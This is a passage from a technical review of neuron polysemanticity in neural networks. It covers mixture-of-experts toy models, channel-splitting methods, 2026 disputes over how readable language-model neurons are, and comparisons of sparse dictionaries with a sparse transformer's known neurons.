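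Routing also restricts how a network can represent features. Suppose a network has only two dimensions for three features, A, B and C, each of which is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. A dense network, which uses both dimensions for every input, could arrange the features in the triangle from earlier, or give A its own dimension and represent B and C with opposite signs in the other. A network with two one-dimensional experts can use only the second arrangement, and if k = 1, it can use only one dimension for each input. The table gives the total squared error for each combination of features, with zero biases and the best choice of expert.

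| Network | A with B, or A with C | B with C | All three | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, triangle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.0165 |
| Dense, A separate | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.020 |
| Two experts, A separate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.038 |

The more mixed of the two dense arrangements has the lower error. The experts produce a cleaner arrangement but lose a feature whenever A occurs with B or C, because the router can't use both experts.

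Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found a similar exchange in larger toy models. They adapted the networks of Elhage and colleagues so that each expert compresses the features into its own m dimensions and tries to rebuild them:

x′ = Σₑ wₑ ReLU((Wᵉ)ᵀWᵉx + bᵉ)

The sum covers only the chosen experts, and wₑ is the fraction the router assigns to expert e. In one comparison with 20 features, a dense network with six dimensions represented ten, while three experts with two dimensions each represented eight. Features within an expert still overlapped, but features in different experts did not interfere.

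They then gave every network 20 dimensions in total and 100 equally important features. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and this number fell as they divided the dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts. The expert networks tended to represent only about as many features as they had dimensions. The dense network's loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower than the expert networks', though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

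The trend from 4 to 20 experts needs some caution. The measure of features per dimension is

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

where ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the squared weights in expert e. Chaudhari and colleagues describe pₑ both as the probability that the router uses expert e and as the expert's average fraction. These are the same only when k = 1. The probabilities add up to k, so dividing by k gives an ordinary average. The fractions add up to 1, so dividing by k would halve the measure for the network with 10 experts, where k = 2, and cut it to a fifth for the one with 20, where k = 5. The network with four experts has k = 1, so its advantage over the dense network doesn't depend on which definition they used.

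A second set of experiments used very small networks and varied the sparsity and importance of one feature. Dense networks switched abruptly between leaving the feature out, mixing it with others and giving it a full dimension, as Elhage and colleagues had found. With several experts, the changes were more gradual, and one expert usually specialised in the most important feature. But each expert was as large as the whole dense network, so adding experts also added capacity. For instance, with two features and one dimension, the dense network dropped the less important feature when features were common, while a network with two experts had enough capacity to keep it.

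Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean less superposition, which can still leave neurons polysemantic, so none of this shows that experts make neurons monosemantic in the sense used so far. As in the original toy models, the dimensions inside an expert have no privileged basis. The exception is an expert with a single dimension. If that dimension represents only one feature, it is a pure unit, which is an argument for using many very small experts.

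Some researchers have built language models with experts to improve interpretability. Chaudhari and colleagues describe two such designs from 2025. MoE-X has wide experts with ReLU neurons, and its router accounts for how sparse each expert's activations are. Because it combines routing with the activation sparsity of the earlier remedies, any gain in readability could come from either. Monet instead has a number of experts comparable to the size of a vocabulary. Its readable unit is the expert, so researchers can remove a capability by switching off the experts that carry it. Chaudhari and colleagues think such designs often prioritize editing a model's capabilities over explaining how experts represent features.

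With routing, the network's own neurons should become less polysemantic as the same number of them is divided among more experts, whereas using a dictionary gives no reason to expect this. The toy models support this prediction for superposition. In ordinary language models the effect seems small, since Cammarata found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly equally readable in his preliminary audits. Even a clear difference would need checking, because a router that sends an expert only a few kinds of token can make that expert's neurons look selective.

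### Splitting a mixed channel in a finished network

The preliminary report on incidental polysemanticity suggested duplicating a polysemantic neuron and training the copies until they diverged. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also make copies in a trained image classifier, but they choose which of the original's connections each copy keeps instead of training the network further.

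A channel here is a unit of a convolutional network, like InceptionV1's cat-and-car unit. The method first has to find channels that respond to unrelated things:

1. It estimates how much each channel contributes to the score of each image class, by multiplying the channel's activation by the effect that a small change in it would have. A channel that matters for two or more classes is a candidate.
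2. For each of these classes, it measures how much every channel in the preceding layer contributes to the candidate on average. This gives one list of contributions per class.
3. If the cosine similarity between two lists is below 0.5, it counts the channel as polysemantic.

The last step is needed because a channel can matter for two classes without being mixed. A dog detector matters for many breeds, but the same earlier channels should activate it each time. Channel 1660 in the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two lists have a similarity of only 0.47.

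Hesse and colleagues split such a channel by inserting a new layer just before it. For example, the channel might compute 2P + 3R + T, where P, R and T are earlier channels. P matters mainly for clocks, R mainly for cauliflowers, and T for both. The new layer has three channels in its place. The first drops the connection to R, the second drops the connection to P, and the third, a residual channel, keeps only the connection to T.

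| Image | Original (2P + 3R + T) | Clock channel (2P + T) | Cauliflower channel (3R + T) | Residual channel (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock (P = 1, R = 0, T = 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cauliflower (P = 0, R = 1, T = 0.5) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Adding the first two new channels counts T twice, so the network subtracts the residual channel to recover the original value exactly, and the classifier's predictions stay the same. The subtraction works for the weighted sums, but not for values that have each passed through a ReLU.

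The researchers tested every channel in that layer that met their definition, using images they had not used for the splitting. On images of its own concept, a new channel's activation averaged 114% or 125% of the original's. On images of the other concept, the averages were −9% and −21%. The residual channel's activation was close to zero. Feature visualization for channel 1660 had shown clock parts and cauliflower patterns together. The new channels mostly separated them, though faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock channel, possibly because the two channels still share many connections.

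The split is exact, while a dictionary that describes the same layer with separate latents only approximates its activations. The split channels are also part of the network, so standard tools work on them directly. Hesse and colleagues contrast this with PURE, an earlier method that sorts a unit's activations by the earlier units that caused them but doesn't change the network.

However, the new channels feed into the old one, which passes the same mixed value to later layers as before. A later unit still can't distinguish a clock signal from a cauliflower signal using that channel alone, so it still has to compare several channels. If the mixing causes errors, splitting the channel in this way won't correct them.

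The method assumes that the concepts in a mixed channel arrive through different earlier channels. A dictionary doesn't need this assumption, because it is fitted to patterns across a layer's activations, wherever they came from. The test on new images supports the assumption for the channels that Hesse and colleagues selected, but they selected channels whose inputs already differed, so the test doesn't show how many other polysemantic channels have separable inputs. A more direct test would be to ablate the cauliflower channel and check whether the network gets worse at recognising cauliflowers but not clocks.

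Two concepts may also be related even if they reach a neuron through different earlier units. If InceptionV1's cat-and-car unit really detects V shapes, it may still receive signals for pointed faces and car fronts from different earlier units. The method could then divide one meaningful detector into two narrower ones. If neurons develop by recursive generalization, many splits might likewise separate a neuron's main meaning from the meanings that grew out of it.

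Hesse and colleagues handle two concepts at a time and rely on image labels, so they expect their method to work best in late layers, where channels correspond more closely to the classes. *DUNE* (2026) removes both restrictions. It takes unlabelled images that strongly activate a unit, measures how much each earlier unit contributed to each activation, and clusters these patterns of contributions. Each cluster gets its own subunit. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so their summed activations equal the original activation without a residual channel to subtract. The user still has to choose how finely to cluster, much as the user of a dictionary has to choose its size, and fine and coarse clusterings reproduce the original unit equally exactly.

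## Whether neurons in ordinary language models need a remedy

Sparse dictionaries and redesigned networks are worth the extra work only if ordinary neurons are too mixed to read. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire, Transluce and Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that most neurons in ordinary language models can be read. Their results are much better than those of 2023, partly because the tools have improved and partly because the researchers judge neurons differently.

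### From 1.7% to 90%

Ordinary neurons scored very poorly on interpretability in two 2023 studies. In Bricken and colleagues' experiment, the rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project used language models to write and test descriptions of neurons. Even by its most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable, according to Cammarata, who started the project.

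His estimate from October 2026 is very different. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have a single main function, including many that also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related functions, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

Better descriptions explain part of the increase. For example, each description now available for Llama 3.1 8B's neurons is the best of 20 candidates, chosen by how well a specially trained model could predict the neuron's activations from it. Goodfire uses AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it. The models also differ, since Bricken and colleagues studied one with only a single layer. But part of the increase comes from a change in what the researchers count.

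A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. A ReLU neuron has only one pole because its activation is never negative. Newer models such as Qwen3 have gated neurons, which read from the stream along two directions, g and u:

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(z) is z · sigmoid(z), which is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large and positive. The first factor, SiLU(g · x), therefore works as a gate, and when the gate is open, the second factor, u · x, determines the sign of the activation. If g · x is 4, the gate is about 3.93. If u · x is 2, the activation is then about 7.9 and the neuron adds 7.9 times its write vector to the stream, while if u · x is −2, it subtracts the same amount.

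Counting poles separately can make neurons look less polysemantic, so the 90% figure is not the share of neurons that are monosemantic. Suppose a neuron has positive activations on French text and negative ones on baseball. The neuron is polysemantic, but each pole responds to one feature. Lecomte and colleagues' account of accidental mixing predicts this kind of sharing wherever activations can be negative. The sharing may do little harm, because the sign shows which feature is present and a reader can describe each pole separately.

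Cammarata acknowledges that the figure also depends on how weak a firing can be and still count. A neuron that responds to Donald Trump also fires weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one that responds to the *Titanic* fires weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's firings seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the team's tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. When he examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

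This choice can matter a lot. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 tokens. Its activation is 8 on 100 of them, all about ships, and 0.5 on the other 900, which have nothing in common.

| How the firings are weighed | Share about ships |
|---|---|
| Every firing counts equally | 10% |
| In proportion to activation | 64% |
| In proportion to squared activation | 97% |
| Only the strongest 3% count | 100% |

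Suppose a neuron activates strongly on ships and weakly on many unrelated things. Someone who samples all its activations equally would call it polysemantic, while someone who looks only at the strongest would call it a ship detector. Which description is better depends on whether the weak activations affect what the network does.

### What the weak firings contribute

Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the router in each layer chooses experts that together have 4,096 neurons, and a shared expert also processes every token. They kept the 320 strongest activations in the chosen experts, set the other 92.2% to zero and left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

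So the model can do without most weak firings most of the time, but the 2.9% rise in loss isn't negligible. If training with a tenth of the compute raises a model's loss by 12%, as in the earlier example about dictionaries, a 2.9% rise is like losing a little less than half of the training compute. The rise could also be much larger on some tokens than on others. If all of it fell on 5% of tokens, the loss on those tokens would go up by 58% of the model's average loss.

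The 92.2% figure covers only the experts that the router chose. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, also counts the shared expert. The shared expert's neurons all stay on under Goodfire's rule, so the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together requires keeping only 12% for the same rise in loss.

The reply also extends the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense. It allows loss to rise by 2.9% and measures how many neurons each model must keep. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons kept falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many per token. The other dense families show the same pattern, though the increase is often much smaller.

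| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Some of the increase may come from the test itself. Larger models have lower losses, so 2.9% allows them a smaller absolute rise, such as 0.058 for a loss of 2 compared with 0.087 for a loss of 3. Ranking neurons by activation also ignores the lengths of their write vectors, so with a better ranking, fewer neurons might be enough at every model size.

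A model that needs more neurons per token doesn't necessarily have neurons that are harder to read. A larger model does more with each token, and all 286,000 neurons could have clear meanings. The reply did not label any neurons, and it leaves testing the 90% estimate to a planned separate study. By the reply's numbers, someone who wants to account for everything the largest Gemma 3 model does with one token can discard nearly 80% of the firings and still have hundreds of thousands left to read.

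### Describing the strong firings

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence through extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and concentrated on describing these. To find out what a neuron does, they traced which earlier neurons drove each firing and which later neurons it affected, and grouped the firings into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

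They then tested written descriptions of the neurons in several ways:

- A judge model that saw only the description could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated activations into the network undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be restored.
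- Using the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but also 495 that don't, so only 16% of its choices would be right. Passages that nearly fit the description, such as ones about Utah for the Colorado neuron, would be a harder test.

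Simulation is a harder test because a description has to predict both when a neuron fires and how strongly, and the network has to be able to use the prediction. However, a polysemantic neuron could pass any of these tests if its description listed all its meanings. The results show that the strong firings have short descriptions, which is useful to a reader but doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

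They also treat similarity of meaning as less important than whether a neuron plays the same part in the network's computation each time it fires. Hesse and colleagues used almost the same information, the contributions of earlier units, to decide where to split a mixed channel in an image classifier. A neuron with two modes could therefore be seen either as successfully described or as a candidate for splitting.

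#### Selectivity that comes from the router

Some of the apparent selectivity of an expert's neurons may come from the router, which sorts the tokens before they arrive. inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models. The expert neurons looked unusually selective, meaning their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens their router had sent them. inneratom-ai then replaced the router's groups with groups made by k-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity in those two models comes from sorting the tokens first.

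The check has not yet covered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. Routing also can't explain the estimate for Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router. Selectivity that comes from a router is still real when the network runs, because the router never sends the other tokens to the neuron, but it means the model already has part of a remedy built in. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is a general trend. They propose that gated layers may have let models hold more features without losing sparsity, and that mixture-of-experts layers enforce sparsity. Some of the difference between 2023 and 2026 may therefore come from newer designs, which were adopted for reasons unrelated to readability.

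#### Texts that nobody has tested

A description based on ordinary text may also fail on unusual text. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, that the results depend heavily on the researchers' choice of prompts and documents. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected and harmful behaviour, which is most likely on inputs unlike the training data.

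The post lists several kinds of text to try, including random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, jailbreaks, and "glitch tokens", which make models behave strangely. It also proposes that any explanation should help predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Weak firings matter too, because an unusual prompt might strongly activate a neuron that ordinary text activates only weakly.

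### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

Before Goodfire's work, Arora and colleagues had shown that ordinary neurons can form small circuits. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and tested them on 40 new pairs. A circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

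That is about as small as the circuits they found with sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders had done better in earlier comparisons, but two changes of method removed their advantage.

The first was to measure neurons' activations before their write vectors combine them. If a neuron's activation is 2 and its write vector is (0.3, −0.1, 0.2), it changes three coordinates of the output by 0.6, −0.2 and 0.4. A circuit made of output coordinates has to include all three to preserve this neuron's contribution, and in a real model a write vector can affect thousands. Measuring the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

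The second change was a better way to choose the neurons. Ablating them one at a time would take too long, so researchers estimate all their effects together from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each activation would affect the output. Gradients can be misleading when the change is large. The usual correction, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the activations for the two sentences. It took ten passes through the model in this study, and it can be noisy in deep networks.

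The replacement, called RelP, needs one pass. It freezes part of each nonlinear step at its current value, which makes the rest linear. For example, SiLU reaches its minimum output, about −0.28, at an input of about −1.28. The gradient there is zero, which suggests that the input has no effect, yet setting the input to zero would raise the output to zero. RelP treats sigmoid(−1.28), about 0.22, as a constant, so it credits the input with −1.28 × 0.22, or about −0.28, the whole output.

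Where two quantities multiply, as in a gated neuron, RelP also halves the gradient, because otherwise each factor in 2 × 3 would get credit for the full 6. The researchers used these approximations only to choose neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

These results show that the model's agreement behaviour depends on few neurons, but not that a person could interpret those neurons, since the test doesn't involve describing them. A neuron that marks plural subjects in these sentences could do something unrelated in a recipe. The test sentences also follow four fixed patterns, and mean ablation preserves whatever the sentences have in common.

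The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model, the circuit for closing strings had nine connections. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison, but weight sparsity is meant to reduce the number of connections, and readable neurons alone don't reduce it.

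#### From Dallas to Austin

A second task comes closer to testing whether the neurons are interpretable. The model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires linking Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. Tracing this prompt identified 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas, one for capitals and one for outputting "Austin". Earlier work with cross-layer transcoders on a different model had found the same six categories.

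The researchers then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant to see how the answer changed. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any group except the one for the general idea of a state altered the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's description.

One neuron fires on the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. On most of 50 such questions, changing that neuron's activation alone could make the model's first choice the state instead of its capital.

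This is good evidence that some neurons carry recognisable steps of reasoning. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of those the method found, and the researchers chose them for their clear descriptions. They had also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to group them.

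A much smaller study, *do we need sparsity afterall*, based on about 20 hours of work on Gemma 2 2B, also found that neurons chosen by their effects are easier to interpret. Comparing activations across prompts often showed that the neurons with the largest effects on the answer had a stable role, such as tracking a person or object, that was not visible in the neurons as a whole.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

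A neuron can fire in many situations, but it has only one write vector. Everything it adds to the stream lies along that vector, in one direction or the other. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore look at what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. (In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they use neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models.)

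One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", although its inputs alone make it look like a textbook polysemantic neuron and its automated description doesn't mention the shared name. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it adds "John" by subtracting its write vector. A reader who ignored the sign would conclude that it has the opposite effect.

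This neuron may not have been polysemantic. In both prompts the next word is probably "John", and that is a property of the input even though the prompts have little else in common. The same explanation fits the *Titanic* neuron's firings before "boat". A tool that searches the preceding text for a shared topic will miss such features and label the neuron polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This tests superposition because if two unrelated features share a neuron, its write vector should usually carry something of both. Whenever one feature activated the neuron, it would also add some of the other, and other neurons would have to cancel the error. The low rate is evidence that such sharing is rare, as long as the J-lens, their tool for reading write vectors, shows both concepts when both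 are there.

Other work on the same Llama model still tries to disentangle its neurons. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) introduce ROTATE, which needs neither a trained dictionary nor any text. It scores every word and word piece in the vocabulary by comparing its vector with a neuron's weight vector. When the neuron has one coherent meaning, a few scores are very large and most are close to zero, so the scores have high kurtosis. ROTATE searches for rotations of the neuron's weights that maximize this kurtosis, and treats the resulting directions as separate "vocabulary channels".

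The two results may be compatible. A neuron could have channels for "John", "Johann" and "Jean", which Shone and Dunlap would presumably count as one concept or as related ones. But if its channels were for "John" and "volcano", the 1% figure would be hard to explain. Researchers could largely settle whether the results are compatible by taking a random sample of neurons and rating how closely their channels are related, without knowing which channels came from the same neuron.

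#### Facts spread over readable neurons

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This bears on another objection to studying single neurons, that a concept's representation might change from one layer to the next, so that a description found in one layer would be useless in another.

They also looked at facts, which seem to be spread over many neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually did require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader could still make sense of them.

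Linsefors raises the question of how, on her own view, a language model could store more facts than it has neurons without superposition in those neurons. One possible answer is that facts share neurons the way words share letters. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons from a thousand, so a thousand readable neurons could distinguish far more than a thousand facts.

Whether that is superposition depends on what counts as a feature. General concepts such as "Gospel" and "John" can each have their own neuron. But if every fact is a feature, there are more features than neurons and the facts' activation patterns overlap, which is superposition by the usual definition. So a layer can have readable neurons and still store facts in superposition. Bushnaq's example of animals and their attributes is also ambiguous about what counts as a feature.

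Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. The article also reports that Neel Nanda calls the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. If combinations carry much of the meaning, a dictionary could still help find them, even in a network whose individual neurons need no remedy.

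## Direct comparisons of dictionaries, neurons and redesigned networks

Researchers usually test dictionaries, ordinary neurons and redesigned networks on different models and with different measures, so the results are hard to compare. For example, reconstruction error applies to dictionaries but not to neurons, which are already part of the network. A few studies compare two or more approaches using the same measures. They test whether dictionaries can find units that the researchers already know, how well a dictionary's latents separate labelled concepts compared with the network's own units, and how useful each approach is for detecting or changing a model's behaviour.

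### Dictionaries tested on known neurons

Korznikov and colleagues used the Sparse Transformer's neurons as ground truth for testing dictionaries. In the version with 8,192 neurons per layer, a layer's output is a sum of at most eight write vectors from a fixed list, and a good dictionary should recover that list.

They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. The SAE rebuilt the layer's output from the output itself, while the transcoder predicted it from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 latents with at most eight active, the same numbers as the layer. For each neuron, they found the latent direction with the highest cosine similarity to the neuron's write vector, then averaged these similarities over all neurons. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, where 1 would be a perfect match.

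These similarities correspond to angles of about 45 and 62 degrees. If the latents were random directions in this 256-dimensional space, the best match for each neuron would average about 0.23, so the SAE's score is closer to chance than to a perfect match. The transcoder did much better, but it could have averaged 0.709 by finding every neuron approximately or by finding about 62% of them exactly and the rest no better than chance. It recovered read vectors less well (0.564) than write vectors, so it was better at finding what a neuron adds to the stream than what makes the neuron fire.

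The researchers repeated the comparison with other limits on the number of active latents and with two other kinds of dictionary, Batch TopK (described earlier) and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Dictionary | Transcoder: error | SAE: error | Transcoder: match with write vectors | SAE: match with write vectors |
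|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| Batch TopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder did better in every comparison, and better reconstruction doesn't fully explain why. The Matryoshka transcoder had the same error as the standard SAE but matched the neurons better (0.559 compared with 0.464). Raising the SAE's active latents from 8 to 16 cut its error by almost a third but hardly changed how well it matched the neurons.

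#### How a good reconstruction can miss the real units

One reason is that different neurons can produce the same output. Suppose a layer has three neurons. The first fires on signal a and writes (1, 0). The second fires on signal b and writes (0, 1). The third fires only when signals p and q are both present, and writes (1, 1).

| Signals present | Neurons that fire | Output | Latents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
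| a | First | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b | Second | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| a and b | First and second | (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| p and q | Third | (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

An SAE with only two latents reconstructs every output perfectly but misses the third neuron. Adding a latent along (1, 1) wouldn't help it distinguish the last two rows, because their outputs are identical.

A transcoder can distinguish them because it receives the signals themselves. It also needs more than the same two latents. Its first latent would have to fire on a, and on p and q together, but not on p or q alone. One weighted sum followed by a ReLU can't do this if a sometimes occurs with p. To predict the outputs correctly, the transcoder needs something that performs the third neuron's function.

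Interference causes another problem. Every output here is a sum of at most eight fixed vectors with nonnegative strengths, exactly as the SAE assumes, but its encoder still has to identify the active neurons from that sum in a single step. If the write vectors had length 1 and pointed in random directions, and eight neurons fired with strength 1, the highest false reading among the other 8,184 would be about 0.67. If one of the eight fired at only 0.5, the encoder could easily pick a wrong latent instead.

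The transcoder doesn't have this difficulty. The layer selects its active neurons using one weighted sum of the input per neuron, so a transcoder with the same read vectors would always select the right ones. This makes the test easier for the transcoder in one respect, although it has to learn both its read and write vectors. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the transcoder still did better when its limit on active latents differed from the layer's, but even then it had the same basic form as the layer, with a read vector and a write vector for each unit. Its advantage might be smaller in a model with gated neurons, which have two read vectors each.

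Missing a rarely firing neuron also adds little to the reconstruction error. One of the Sparse Transformer's neurons fires on 0.45% of tokens and another on 0.01%. If their outputs are equally strong when they fire, missing the rarer one adds about 1/45 as much error as missing the other, but both count equally in the average similarity.

The SAE result applies to dictionaries trained on a layer's output. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on the neurons' activations, before the write vectors combine them. In the Sparse Transformer, those activations are already sparse, so an SAE trained on them could do well just by copying the neurons.

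The test also treats the neurons as the correct answer, even when a neuron isn't fully monosemantic. The neuron that fires strongly on punctuation before a surprise also fires weakly on "it" in an unrelated sentence. A dictionary that separated these two uses might describe the model better but score lower on the test.

#### Benchmarks with invented features

Researchers can avoid that ambiguity by inventing the features themselves, as in the earlier tests with 3,200 artificial features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is meant to make such tests larger and more realistic. Their previous paper, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), reports that SAEs learn incorrect features if they have the wrong number of active latents.

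The Sparse Transformer results partly agree. The SAE's match with the true neurons fell from 0.464 to 0.378 with half the correct number of active latents, but stayed about the same with twice the correct number. If features often occur together, too low a limit on active latents can favour using one latent for several features, as in the tradeoff Mencattini and colleagues analysed. Nobody knows the correct number for an ordinary language model, so an SAE there lacks an advantage it had in this test.

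Board games also let researchers check features against known answers, because the state of the board is known at every move. Huben (2024) reports that SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT, a model trained on the game Othello. The SAEs may have missed features the model uses, or the model may use different features from those the researcher listed.

In tests with invented features, researchers know the correct answer, but they also choose how often the features occur and which occur together. The Sparse Transformer learns its features from real text, but only from simple children's stories, and its strict sparsity may make its features unlike those of an ordinary model.

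### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used the Sparse Transformer to test whether having too few neurons can make them polysemantic. They trained a dense "student" layer of 1,024 neurons to copy the middle layer, which has 8,192. The student had no limit on how many neurons could fire, and it learned only from the original layer's inputs and outputs. Its final error was 0.078, about twice the SAE's.

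To find which student neurons had taken over each original neuron's function, the researchers averaged the student's activations over the tokens on which that original neuron fires, then scaled the averages to add up to 1. For a typical original neuron, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the other direction, about 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of a typical student neuron's activity.

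The original neurons that share a student neuron can be quite different. Of the four with the most influence on student neuron 310, one responds to "own" and makes words for body parts more likely, one responds to "they" and makes verbs more likely, one responds to "together" and makes "again" or "in" more likely, and one responds to "upon" and makes expressions of time more likely.

The figures of 20 and 150 are nearly the same result counted in two ways. If each of the 8,192 original neurons spreads over 20 of the student's 1,024, each student neuron must receive about 160 on average. The shortage of neurons alone would require much less mixing, since each student neuron could in principle represent just eight original neurons, perhaps ones with related meanings. Instead, each original neuron spreads over several student neurons in overlapping patterns, as the superposition account predicts.

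However, the measure probably overstates the spread. Up to eight original neurons fire at once, so the student's average activity when one fires includes its responses to the others. Some of the 20 student neurons may therefore respond only to features that often accompany the original neuron's feature.

Comparing the weights gives evidence that depends less on which neurons fire together. For each student neuron, the researchers averaged the original neurons' read vectors, weighted by their shares, and did the same for the write vectors. These averages typically had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the student neuron's real weights, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the shares. The student's weights therefore contain a mixture of the original neurons' weights. But a similarity of 0.60 accounts for only about 36% of a vector's squared length, so the calculated mixture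 leaves out much of what the student neuron does.

Original neurons that often fire together also seem to share more of the student's neurons. The total variation distance between two neurons' shares is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It averaged about 0.29 for pairs that fire together much more often than chance and 0.44 for pairs that tend not to fire together. Part of this difference comes from the measure, because two neurons that always fired on the same tokens would have identical average shares whatever the student's weights were. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems against the toy models, in which features that rarely occur together are the easiest to combine.

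#### What compression says about a shortage of neurons

The experiment is good evidence that a shortage of neurons can cause polysemanticity with features learned from real text, not just invented ones. A layer that has to reproduce the work of eight times as many neurons develops neurons that respond to unrelated things. The experiment can't show how often this happens in networks that are dense from the start, because those networks don't have to copy anything. They can learn broader features, leave some out, or change how other layers use the output.

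These choices may explain why the neurons stayed readable when, as Cammarata describes, researchers cut a layer of InceptionV1 to ten neurons. That network could merge similar detectors into a general one, but the student could not, since the rest of the Sparse Transformer was unchanged and the student had to produce the outputs of all the specific neurons.

A dense student with 8,192 neurons would be a useful control, because if its neurons were as mixed as the smaller student's, a shortage of neurons couldn't be the main cause of the mixing. This outcome is plausible, since the dense language model with 8,192 neurons per layer was only slightly more readable than the one with 1,024.

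Researchers could also examine the dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer, which learned from the stories directly. They could check whether it has the Sparse Transformer's features and spreads them over its neurons, as the student does. If it has broader features instead, compression would be a poor account of how its neurons became hard to read.

### Separating labelled concepts

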